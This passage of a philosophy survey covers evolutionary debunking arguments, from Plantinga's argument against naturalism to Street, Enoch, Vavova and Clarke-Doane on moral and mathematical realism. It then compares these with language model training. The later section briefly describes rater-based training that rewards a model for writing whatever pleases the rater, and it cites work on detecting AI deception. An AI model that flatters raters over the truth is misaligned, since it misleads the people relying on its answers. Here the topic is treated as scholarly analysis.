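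- **God denies that nobody ensured his reliability.** A rational and all-powerful being would surely have seen to it himself. But he would have needed a working mind in order to design his mind, and since he is omniscient, he knows that he did no such thing.
- **Words such as "knowledge" apply to God only by analogy.** Plantinga already says this to explain how God can know things without having a designer. Perhaps we don't know what would count as a defeater for God. In that case, we don't know that he escapes one either.

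The authors disagree about whether any of these replies succeeds. A better reply may be to reject the assumption of even odds, which is as doubtful here as it was for the worm. Plantinga's main reason for doubting evolved minds was that selection rewards behaviour, and that reason does not apply to God.

That reply creates a problem, because Plantinga's argument about Hume doesn't mention selection. A theist thinks that at least one mind, God's, is perfectly reliable although nobody made it so. She therefore can't discredit a mind just because it had no designer.

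### The same argument among Christians

In *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Stacey and McNabb (2024), both Catholics, adapt Plantinga's reasoning to a dispute between churches. They argue against Protestants who believe both that the Bible is the sufficient and uniquely authoritative source of Christian doctrine (*sola scriptura*, "by scripture alone") and that the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into serious error.

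They argue that if both beliefs are true, an individual Christian's views on disputed doctrines are probably unreliable. The Bible is a collection of ancient texts full of metaphor, and its human authors sometimes appear to contradict one another. Readers need a method for interpreting it, and the Bible does not supply one. Even the first Protestant reformers disagreed about what it says about the Eucharist, the ritual meal of bread and wine. Church tradition might help, but the Protestant thinks the oldest churches went badly wrong. She therefore has a defeater for all her disputed theological beliefs, including the two that the argument starts from.

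Stacey and McNabb don't conclude that such Protestants must be irrational. A Protestant might find it overwhelmingly clear that her reading is correct, or believe that the Holy Spirit has specially guided her or her church. But if she relies on special guidance, she gives up the traditional Protestant claim that any sincere Christian can find the essential doctrines in the Bible. She also can't expect to convince Catholics by quoting the Bible, since she thinks they lack the guidance needed to read it correctly.

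This argument is stronger than Plantinga's in two ways. It starts from a disagreement we can observe, among careful readers of the Bible, while Plantinga's population of evolved creatures is imaginary. It also casts doubt only on disputed theology, so the Protestant can still use her memory, logic and knowledge of history to examine that doubt.

The doubt is hard to confine to Protestants. Catholic and Orthodox Christians each rely on a church that they believe God guides, but the two churches disagree about the authority of the pope, so at least one is wrong about an important doctrine. Someone deciding which church to trust must use her own judgement about texts and history, much as a Protestant does. Naturalists and theists also disagree after long and careful thought. That may be a reason for all of them to be less confident, but the reason does not depend on how their minds evolved.

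### Does the comparison favour theism?

Descartes tried to answer scepticism by proving that a non-deceiving God exists, but he had to trust his reasoning to trust the proof. According to Nunley, Ernest Sosa argues that theists and naturalists are both in this position, since both can explain coherently why human minds are reliable but must use their own minds to do so. Plantinga replies that coherence is not enough, since a person could consistently believe both that an evil demon rules her and that her mind is reliable. That is true, but coherence is not enough for the theist's explanation either. Hendricks and Anderson note that, in Plantinga's view, not even God could give a non-circular argument for his own reliability.

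Ordinary scepticism is therefore a problem for everyone. Plantinga claims that the naturalist has a further problem, because her own account of her origins gives her reason to doubt that her mind is reliable. That problem seems to arise for a naturalist who thinks that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, and perhaps for a theist who has no idea what God wants, but not for a naturalist who thinks that content guides behaviour or a theist who is confident that God wants us to know things.

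Even for a theist in the last group, her advantage isn't much of a reason to believe in God. Someone might believe that kindly aliens redesigned the human brain to make it accurate. If that were true, her mind would probably be reliable, but this is hardly a reason to believe in the aliens. As with the preliminary argument, reliable minds support theism over naturalism only if theism makes them more probable. If we can't narrow either probability beyond a range of 0.2 to 0.9, we can't tell whether it does.

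## Does evolution undermine moral and mathematical beliefs?

Many of the difficulties with Plantinga's argument arise because it puts all of a naturalist's beliefs in doubt at once. She can't check her mind without using it, and if she doubts everything, she also doubts the theory that made her doubt. Other philosophers make narrower arguments, known as debunking arguments. They trust perception, memory and science, including evolutionary theory, and argue that the theory gives us reason to doubt our beliefs about one subject, usually morality.

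Richard Joyce, one of their best-known defenders, imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that you believe this only because someone secretly gave you the pill, you would have an undercutting defeater. Napoleon did lose, but you would no longer have any reason to think so. Unlike the drug XX, which makes people unreliable about everything, the pill affects only one belief, so you could check that belief in a library.

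### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the pattern for beliefs about what is good, right or worth doing. In outline, it is:

1. Evolution explains why we believe that p, where p is a claim about value.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about values.
3. So we are not justified in believing that p.

A process tracks the truth about a subject if it tends to give us beliefs because they are true. Kahane assumes that evolution tracks the truth about our physical surroundings, since any explanation of why we have eyes must mention that they show us what is there. Plantinga denies this, so someone who relies on Kahane's assumption to debunk morality agrees with Plantinga's critics that evolution tracks the truth about physical things such as tigers.

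The argument also assumes objectivism, the view that truths about value do not depend on what we value. Evolution explains why people find sugar delicious, but this doesn't make anyone doubt that sugar is delicious, because its deliciousness depends only on how it tastes to us. If goodness similarly depended on what we value, there would be no independent truth about it that our evolved beliefs could get wrong.

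Kahane calls the first premise extremely ambitious, although he doesn't think the details matter much. If our moral tendencies spread by genetic drift rather than selection, they would be even more like the result of a coin toss. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses debunkers have relied on, and suggests that a better one is unlikely to be found. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* argues that we don't yet have the evidence to choose between accounts of moral evolution that would debunk morality and those that would not, and that this ignorance may itself lead to scepticism. That last step resembles Plantinga's claim about inscrutable probabilities. Draper's reply, that unhelpful information about a belief's origin is no reason to give up the belief, applies here too.

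Louise Hanson objected in 2017 that even if selection explains our moral beliefs, it does not do so in a way that bears on whether they are justified. Auditions explain why an orchestra is full of good violinists, but not why any one of them plays well. Selection may likewise explain why a moral belief is common without explaining why any particular person holds it. Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, replies that selection is part of the causal explanation of each individual's moral beliefs. That seems right, because selection among a person's ancestors, unlike an audition, helped determine which genes that person could inherit.

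### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) makes the most discussed debunking argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, regardless of the attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection.

Street begins with the values people share. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks we should punish people for helping us, and creatures with that view would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that being groomed calls for grooming in return, and that these tendencies later shaped what people said and believed. She doesn't claim that selection acted directly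 on the judgements themselves, since they probably aren't heritable. A different evolutionary history would have given us different values. Darwin thought that if people had evolved in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

A realist then has to say whether the pressures that shaped our values had anything to do with the truth about value.

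Suppose the realist says that evolutionary pressures did not push our value judgements toward the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, since the boat might get there, but only by chance. The realist may answer that we can steer, because people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street replies that we can assess one value judgement only by relying on others. If nearly all the judgements we started with were mistaken, we have been relying on mistaken judgements to correct other mistaken judgements.

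The realist could instead say that selection favoured our ancestors because they could recognise moral truths, just as it favoured cheetahs because they could run fast. Street calls this the tracking account and points out that, as a scientific hypothesis, it has to compete with others. Her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex connects touching a hot surface with pulling your hand away. The table compares the two accounts on three of her examples.

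| What needs explaining | Adaptive link account | Tracking account |
|---|---|---|
| People think they should care for their children | Parents who thought so raised more of them | It is true, and knowing this was useful |
| People tend to favour their own group over outsiders | This directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it | No good explanation, if the tendency is a mistake |
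| Nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful | It is false |

The adaptive link account explains more and doesn't need to mention moral truths. Street thinks her argument spares ordinary factual beliefs because we can't explain why they were useful without mentioning the facts they are about. For example, it was useful to believe that a predator was coming because the predator might have eaten anyone who didn't believe it. Moral truths, as most realists conceive of them, don't affect survival in this way.

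Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, such as whatever makes people flourish, and our ancestors could have noticed what made people flourish. Street replies that people with different evolved values would have identified goodness with a different natural property, so the realist must still explain why our identification is the correct one.

Street rejects realism to avoid the conclusion that our moral beliefs are unjustified, which she finds far-fetched. If what is valuable depends on what we value, evolution could not have led us far from the truth, because it helped make us creatures who value things. Joyce, by contrast, thinks that moral claims purport to describe facts independent of us. The evolutionary account of moral belief "nowhere presupposes" that any of these beliefs is true, so he concludes that we have no grounds for holding them. He suggests that we might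 keep talking about right and wrong as a useful fiction.

Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, thinks Street draws the wrong lesson. If a man tells you about a new species of bird and you then learn that he is a pathological liar, you should stop believing in the bird, but you would not conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. This is a fair point about debunking in general, but Street has an answer. Many people are more certain that torture is wrong than that moral realism is true, so they would sooner give up realism. The bird case is different because nobody is more certain that the new species exists than that birds are independent of us.

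### Is it enough that survival is good?

Enoch (2010) defends realism in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. He thinks the strongest form of the challenge is to explain a correlation. If realists are right, our beliefs about value tend to match the truth, and it would be odd if this were a coincidence. He accepts that values neither cause our beliefs nor are created by them.

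Two things can also go together because a third causes both, as sunshine raises both sunglasses sales and cases of sunburn. For Enoch, the third factor connecting our moral beliefs with moral truths is survival. Selection pushed our ancestors to think well of whatever helped them survive and reproduce, such as health, food and caring for children. Enoch adds the premise that survival or reproductive success is ["at least somewhat good"]. If so, things that promote it are usually somewhat good too. Selection therefore led us towards roughly true beliefs, although their truth did not influence selection. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* lists several other accounts of this kind, each starting from a moral claim. Erik Wielenberg's, for example, assumes that people have rights.

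The obvious objection to these accounts is that they assume survival is good, which is part of what is in dispute. We would believe this whether or not it was true, since creatures indifferent to survival tend not to last. A philosopher among Darwin's bees could argue in the same way that the survival of the hive is good, that selection led bees to value what promotes it, and that bees are therefore roughly right about morality, including their duty to kill their brothers. If we think she would be wrong about that duty, we can't treat our own version of the argument as evidence that we are right.

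Enoch could answer that he is trying to explain a correlation, not convert a sceptic. We also explain why our eyes are reliable by using facts about light that we learned with our eyes, and few people object. But research on vision could have shown that our eyes are unreliable, and it did find illusions and a blind spot in each eye. No similar research could have shown that survival is worthless. A third-factor account therefore shows that realism and evolution are compatible if we are roughly right about value, but it gives no further reason to think that we are.

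### Evidence of error or a demand for proof

The complaint about circularity raises a question about the debunker too. If realists may not use any moral beliefs in their defence, it is hard to see what could count as a defence. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, distinguishes two principles that a debunker might rely on:

- If you have no good reason to think that your belief is true, you cannot rationally keep it.
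- If you have good reason to think that your belief is mistaken, you cannot rationally keep it.

Under both principles, a good reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question. Street has defended something like the first principle, using the example of a person hypnotised into believing that Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth president of the United States (he was the nineteenth). But Vavova points out that nobody could satisfy this principle. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we lose evolutionary theory and have no independent reason to think that our senses are reliable. The principle therefore leads to general scepticism without any premise about evolution.

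Vavova thinks the debunker should use the second principle, which treats beliefs as innocent until proven guilty. The debunker must then give realists evidence that they are mistaken, which Vavova argues requires moral assumptions. For instance, we think adaptive moral beliefs differ from true ones partly because we think racism is wrong, even though suspicion of strangers may once have been adaptive. If we set aside every moral belief, morality might be about anything. It might consist of exactly what selection led us to believe, and we could not estimate how likely that was. If we keep some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad, the realist can use them too.

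Her example of successful debunking is much more modest. Studies have found that people judge otherwise identical CVs more favourably under stereotypically white names than under stereotypically black ones. Someone who has just decided that Emily is a better candidate than Lakisha, and who thinks that names are irrelevant, has good reason to reconsider. Their many other beliefs, including those about what makes a good employee, can help them do so. Vavova suggests as a rule of thumb that the more a debunking argument tries to undermine, the weaker it is likely to be. Guzmán (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, similarly finds that very different formulations of the argument fail. He argues that they fail because they try to judge beliefs by their causes without adequate philosophical premises connecting the two.

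Vavova is right about the first principle, but her version of the second may be too demanding. Suppose a hypnotist spins a roulette wheel, gets 23, and makes you believe that a distant planet has 23 moons. When you learn this, you should give up the belief. It is enough to know that the wheel had nothing to do with the moons and that there are many possible answers, even if you don't know how many moons there are. The debunker may likewise need only an undercutting defeater.

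Vavova could reply that you know roughly what planets and moons are like, whereas we are supposed to know nothing about morality. The debunker's best answer may be to appeal to Darwin's bees. If their moral views are incompatible with ours, at least one side is mistaken, and we can see this without assuming that anything in particular is right or wrong. But a realist may say that the views are compatible, because creatures with different biology have different duties. Darwin's remark also doesn't show that we could easily have evolved to be like bees.

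### Counting lions

Realists often appeal to mathematics here. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if we sometimes hold moral beliefs because we recognise good reasons for them, a purely scientific account of their causes will be incomplete. Such an account would be just as incomplete for competent mathematical beliefs, since a mathematician may accept a theorem because she follows the proof. Numbers, like moral truths as realists understand them, also have no location and can't be physically encountered. If evolution discredits moral beliefs, it may discredit arithmetic too.

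Joyce finds that result so absurd that any argument leading to it must be wrong, but he thinks his own argument avoids it. He says we have no idea how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors "independent of assuming its truth". Clarke-Doane illustrates this with two creatures hiding in the bushes, with one lion on the left and another on the right. The first creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and stays where it is. The second believes that 1 + 1 = 0, walks out and gets eaten. We seem to need the fact that 1 + 1 really is 2 to explain why the first creature did better.

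Clarke-Doane answers that the explanation needs only lions. "There is exactly one lion on the left" doesn't have to mention the number one. If L stands for "is a lion on the left", we can write it as

∃x(Lx ∧ ∀y(Ly → y = x))

"There is exactly one lion on the left" means that something is a lion on the left, and anything that is a lion on the left is that same thing. We can spell out "exactly one lion on the right" and "exactly two lions in all" in the same way. It is then a truth of logic that if there is exactly one lion on each side, and no lion is on both sides, there are exactly two. The second creature dies because there are two lions. It would still have died if, impossibly, the number 1 added to itself had given 0 but the lions had stayed where they were.

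Critics say this reply is not general enough. A fact about lions explains one death, but it doesn't explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helps with lions, cliffs, apples and everything else. Clarke-Doane suggests using a more powerful logic, which lets us say that the same holds for any properties. He admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of that logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

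A realist about numbers can also question whether the facts about numbers could have been different while the facts about the lions stayed the same. According to Hume's principle, the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs. If this is part of what "number" means, the facts about lions settle how many lions there are, and a creature that keeps track of one keeps track of the other. This reply is reasonable for someone who already accepts numbers, but a person who doubts that numbers exist will object that the principle presupposes them.

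Psychology doesn't settle the question either. De Cruz (2016), in *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, says that the evolved ability of humans and other animals to detect how many things are in front of them supports realism about numbers, on the face of it. The ability shows that animals respond to the size of a group, but Joyce and Clarke-Doane disagree about whether they are thereby responding to a number or only to there being, say, two lions.

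### If the facts had been different

Debunkers often say that we would have had the same moral beliefs even if the moral facts had been different. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagined two worlds, alike except that only one contains an objective morality, and said that people would think and act the same way in both.

Philosophers call a belief sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false, and safe if you could not easily have believed something false. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that shows four when it happens to be four. Your belief about the time is true but not sensitive, because if it had been five past, you would still have thought it was four. It is not safe either, because you could easily have looked five minutes later and been wrong.

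Sensitivity is a problematic test for beliefs that could not have been false. To judge what would have happened if it had rained, philosophers usually consider the possible situations where it rains that are otherwise most like the actual one. But there are no possible situations in which 1 + 1 is not 2. On the standard theory, any claim that starts "if 1 + 1 had not been 2" is therefore automatically true, including "if 1 + 1 had not been 2, we would not have believed that it was". Our belief that 1 + 1 is 2 then counts as sensitive, but only trivially. Most realists think that the basic principles of morality are also necessary. On their view, genocide would have been wrong however history had gone.

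A debunker can insist on reasoning about impossible situations anyway, as Plantinga does. It then seems that we would have held the same moral beliefs even if the moral truths had been different. Clarke-Doane replies that the same argument would also undermine ordinary beliefs that nobody gives up because of it, such as the belief that there are chairs. Suppose it is a necessary truth that atoms in a certain arrangement make up a chair. If, impossibly, they had not, we would still have believed that they did.

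A debunker could instead argue that our moral beliefs are not safe, meaning that we could easily have had false ones. This would be so if the moral truth could easily have been different, or if we could easily have believed something else. The moral truth could not easily have been different if it is necessary. Street argues that selection pushed our ancestors relentlessly towards certain values, and if the pressure was strong enough, we could not easily have ended up with others. Clarke-Doane points out the irony that a convincing evolutionary explanation of our basic moral beliefs may help to show that they are safe, provided that they are true.

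He also puts this in terms of objective probability. Let p be a basic moral truth. Since p is necessary, its probability is 1. If evolution was bound to make us believe p, the probability that we believe it is also about 1. So

P(p and we believe p) ≈ 1

and our belief was almost certain to be true. Compared with Plantinga's 0.41, this looks like a triumph for evolved minds, but it depends on p's being true. If p is false, it is necessarily false, and the same calculation gives 0. Someone who wants to know whether to believe p learns only that the answer is close to 1 or equal to 0. Wunder found a similar problem with the probability of God's existence.

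Clarke-Doane proposes a principle, Modal Security, on which the only way information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind, without showing them to be false, is by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. If this is right, evolution probably does not undermine basic moral beliefs. He says it is uncertain whether the principle is true, and one hypothetical case seems to count against it. In this case, every human has a gene that makes them believe that the trillionth digit of pi is even, and brain chemistry rules out any alternative. If the digit is even, it is necessarily even, and nobody could easily have thought otherwise, so the belief is both sensitive and safe. But a person who learned about the gene, and had never seen a calculation of the digit, should surely stop being confident about it.

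### The reliability challenge

The problem with the belief about pi seems to be that nothing connects the gene with the digit. The philosopher Hartry Field turned this thought into a challenge to realism about mathematics. He said that our belief in a theory is undermined if it would be "a huge coincidence" for our beliefs about its subject to be correct.

If realists are right, mathematicians mostly accept true mathematical claims and reject false ones. Proof explains much of this, because correct reasoning from true axioms leads to true theorems. But proofs start from axioms, so they don't explain why mathematicians tend to accept true axioms. If mathematical objects don't cause anything, causal contact with them can't explain it either.

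Joyce's reply about arithmetic doesn't meet this challenge even if he is right about the lions. Clarke-Doane shows why by using logic as an example. A truth of logic follows from any premises, so every explanation implies every truth of logic. If it were enough that the explanation of a belief implied the belief's truth, we could explain our reliability about logic without knowing anything about how people reason. He thinks debunkers have confused the question of whether we have evidence for mathematics with the question of why our mathematical beliefs match the facts. Physicists can hardly describe the world without mathematics, which may be good evidence for it but doesn't explain how a brain comes to be right about objects that never affect it.

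In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter describes the moral version of this challenge, the claim that realism leaves no satisfying explanation of our reliability about moral truths. Elsewhere he divides the challenge into two questions: how our way of forming beliefs is reliable, and how we came to have a reliable way of forming them. A multiplication table is reliable because the right answers are printed on it, but we can still ask how they got there. A realist might similarly say that evolution built belief in the basic moral truths into us. That answers the first question but not the second, which is the one that evolution makes difficult.

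Schechter has worked mainly on logic, where an appeal to selection has a better chance of answering the second part. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* (2013), he considered the idea that reasoning correctly helped our ancestors survive, and found no general reason why such an explanation must fail. Law's counter-inductive hominid starved, and the rules of inference that help a hunter find deer also apply to triangles. This explanation doesn't extend easily to all of mathematics. Standard set theory includes an axiom that there is an infinite set, and being wrong about that didn't make it harder for our ancestors to find food.

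### Can the doubt stay local?

Some philosophers have tried to debunk only part of morality. Most people think it acceptable to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that we object to pushing because our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence but not with harm caused by pulling levers. Greene and Peter Singer conclude that we should discount such reactions, and they take this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

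Kahane doubts that the debunking can stop there. Evolution also explains why we care about other people at all, and why we think pain is bad. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, this is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives and friends, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it. Kahane allows that evolution may have influenced some values more than others, in which case we should reduce our confidence in each in proportion to that influence.

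The doubt may spread beyond morality. Every tiger we have observed was carnivorous, and we take this as a reason to believe that the next one will be too. That is a judgement about what we ought to believe, and evolution presumably explains why we make it. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common objection that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Street accepts that her argument can extend that far. Vavova replies that a debunker who discredits our beliefs about reasons can no longer give us a reason to doubt anything. This problem is much like the loop in Plantinga's argument. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds arguments with the same structure about colour, causation, free will, laws of nature, logic and time.

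The spread is not inevitable, though. A creature can expect the next tiger to be carnivorous without having any beliefs about reasons, and we can check that expectation by observing tigers. Beliefs about predators remain secure as long as the best explanation of their usefulness has to mention predators. Wilkins and Griffiths call this kind of connection a Milvian bridge. But Plantinga argues that a belief's neural properties completely explain its usefulness. Anyone who wants to debunk moral beliefs but keep beliefs about animals therefore has to answer him first. One reply, which Law gives, is that the behavior a belief causes helps to determine its content.

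It is less clear whether mathematics is as secure as zoology. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Clarke-Doane argued that the evolutionary challenge applies equally to moral and mathematical realism. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he still holds that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or empirically justified than our moral ones, but he denies that the two kinds of realism must be either both true or both false.

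His reason is that mathematical disagreements may be like disagreements about Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. Mathematicians once asked whether the postulate was true. They now study geometries in which it holds and others in which it doesn't, and as pure mathematics neither kind is mistaken. If every consistent mathematical theory describes some part of mathematical reality, Field's challenge becomes much easier to meet, because mathematicians need only avoid contradicting themselves to be right about some part of it. A realist who thinks that every mathematical question has a single correct answer can't use this reply.

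Similarly, there might be many properties that resemble rightness, so that every consistent moral code correctly describes one of them. Schechter's example is a society that considers it wrong to cause pointless suffering except on Tuesdays. Its members would be correct about their own version of wrongness. But this wouldn't help someone deciding whether to stop a beating on a Tuesday. She would know that stopping it was right in one sense and not in another, and would still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that because questions about what to do aren't questions about facts, they have an objectivity that mathematical questions lack.

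Many naturalists believe in the mathematics that physics uses but not in moral facts. Clarke-Doane's view would allow them to keep that combination. However, they could not defend it by saying that evolution tracked the truth about numbers but not about right and wrong.

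## Does training a machine on its outputs constrain what it believes?

Nobody can rerun human evolution to see what kinds of belief it produces, but engineers do something comparable with artificial neural networks, and they can look inside the results. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, a program scores these outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The program doesn't score beliefs, so if the network has any, training affects them only through its outputs, much as natural selection affects an animal's beliefs only through its behaviour.

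### Predicting words and tracking the truth

Some researchers have thought this kind of training could not produce beliefs at all. Emily Bender and colleagues compared a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a model can't be sensitive to whether words are true if it only works out which words are likely to follow others.

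In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) answer with the example of an investor who cares only about profit but needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a network may be scored only on how well it predicts words, but telling truth from falsehood may be a good way to predict them. A network that has learned some chemistry should be better at predicting how a chemist's report will continue.

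Levinstein and Herrmann connect this question with the evolutionary debate, quoting Quine on animals that die because they keep drawing the wrong lessons. But they also cite mathematical models of evolution in which an organism does better with a fixed response than by learning about its surroundings, so selection does not favour having beliefs. In other cases, as Stich argued, beliefs are useful but accurate ones are not especially so. The pressure towards accuracy varies with the context, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". This conclusion is more cautious than Quine's or Plantinga's, and it seems right.

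*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the sceptics' reasoning as a debunking argument and compares it with Joyce's argument about morality. The sceptic says that next-word prediction fully explains what a language model writes, so we needn't mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if explaining the output by prediction competes with explaining it by beliefs. Supplying the last word of a syllogism is both a prediction task and a logic task, and a network might predict the word by working out the logic. Anscombe made much the same point to Lewis about the different senses of "because". The reply removes a bad reason for denying that language models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any, or that most of them would be true.

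### What a prediction is scored against

Most language models learn to predict by minimising log loss, which is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next. A lower loss is better. Suppose that 70 percent of the texts that discuss the matter assert that people use only a tenth of their brains, which is false, and the other 30 percent deny it. If a model gives the false assertion a probability of q, its expected loss is

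−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to the falsehood | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.3 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 3.227 |

The loss is lowest when q is 0.7. A model that represented the truth about brains and gave the myth a probability of 0.01 would have a loss more than five times as high. Training therefore pushes the stated probability towards what people write, even when they are wrong.

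The truth may still be useful to the model, because different people write different things. Suppose careless writers produced all the texts that repeat the myth, neuroscientists produced all the others, and the opening words show which kind of writer produced each text. A model that learns to use this cue can bring its loss close to zero. If it then has to predict what a neuroscientist will write about a new question, working out the right answer will help. But working out what neuroscientists think would help just as much, and it would help more where they are mistaken.

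A system can also make accurate predictions from false information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices accurately by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. They use the example to warn about reading beliefs off a network's internal activity, but the same could happen within a network if one part regularly reversed the errors of another. A system that used false information like the uncle's opinions for many other purposes would have to reverse it every time.

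### Scoring what a system does

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further, often by having people or other programs rate its responses and making highly rated responses more likely. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that antibiotics cure colds. A model that writes that they do will get the same high rating whether it shares the false belief, has the true belief but writes whatever pleases the rater, or has no belief about antibiotics and has merely picked up the wording. The rating depends only on the response, just as Paul's survival depended only on his running.

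In one way, a rater's approval is a worse guide to truth than natural selection. A tiger will eat Paul whatever anyone thinks about tigers, but a rater rewards answers that match the rater's own beliefs, even when those are false. Some training instead uses a check such as whether a computer program runs. Like the danger from a tiger, the result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but the check still scores only the model's output.

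Engineers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate chosen examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write that this is about shaping a model's "actions, not beliefs". They point out that if we know any two of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, so its behaviour tells us something about its beliefs. With a language model, we are unsure about both its desires and its beliefs. We could say it wants to reduce its training loss, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this is a goal in the psychological sense, since animals don't think about their genetic fitness either.

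They also mention that we catch a human liar when his deeds contradict his words, but a model that only converses does almost nothing besides produce words. This weakens Law's reply to Plantinga when we apply it to a chatbot. Law's thirsty man shows what he believes by walking five miles south, while a chatbot can only write that there is water to the south. A system that books journeys or edits files gives us more evidence of what it believes.

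### Brains also predict

Plantinga describes a process that selects creatures only for their behaviour. That fits selection between generations, but brains also learn from mistakes within a lifetime, partly by comparing what they expected with what happened. Someone who lifts an empty suitcase that she thinks is full pulls too hard and expects less weight next time. Selection would favour brains that learn like this, because this kind of learning works for fruit, cliffs and predators, and also for things that no ancestor encountered.

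A brain's predictions are also a better guide to the world than a language model's. A brain can predict how heavy a suitcase will be, and the weight doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. But people learn a great deal from one another too, and a child who learns to expect what the neighbours will say about thunder is in much the same position as a language model, which learns to predict text.

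Learning by prediction doesn't answer Plantinga's argument that content is irrelevant to behaviour, since he could call a mismatch between expected and actual signals just another neural event. But if we grant that content is related to wiring, learning by prediction does count against treating a creature's beliefs as a thousand independent coin tosses, because mistakes that lead to surprises tend not to last. It wouldn't correct the beliefs of the tribe that takes everything for a witch, since its members expect to see exactly what we do.

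### Many motives behind one policy

How much could an observer learn from behaviour alone, given unlimited amounts of it? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They call this the person's policy, and they split it into a reward function, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

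p(R) = π

The observer knows an agent's policy π and wants to find its planner p and reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Similarly, if a woman takes an umbrella whenever the sky is cloudy, several explanations fit her behavior perfectly.

| What she values | How she chooses |
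|---|---|
| Staying dry | She takes the best means to what she values |
| Nothing | She takes an umbrella under clouds, whatever she values |
| Carrying an umbrella under clouds | She does whatever she values most at that moment |
| Getting wet | She takes the worst means to what she values |

The last three accounts are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude them by preferring simpler explanations. They measure the complexity of an account or policy by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The accounts in the second and third rows add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest available. A sensible account of a real person would be longer because it would have to describe their actual goals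 and biases. The account in the last row reverses both the values and the planner of the first, which takes only a few extra symbols.

The result about simplicity is less rigorous than the one-line proof. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account had the shortest program. Both results also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation.

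These theorems concern values, but they apply to beliefs too, because a planner's shortcomings can include false beliefs. They go further than the recipe that made the mistaken Paul act like the accurate one. Both Pauls chose the act with the highest expected utility, whereas here the method of choosing can also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people have no real preferences. They point out that we often agree about when someone is being irrational, so we must share assumptions that observation alone did not supply. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

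The observer in these theorems sees only behaviour. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson restricted his interpreter in the same way, while the philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about a person, including what happens inside. Chalmers wants researchers to use such facts to keep a log of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes over time. Finding out which concepts are active would not be enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are active might be representing an instruction to kill people or an instruction not to. Similarly, a system that represents a war might be expecting one or aiming to bring one about.

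Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines have minds by using representation, a broader category than belief. A thermostat that registers 60 degrees represents the temperature, and it can be wrong. Plantinga would call this mere indication, but engineers mostly want to know whether a machine represents things accurately, and they can study that without deciding whether to call the representations beliefs.

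### What varied goals require

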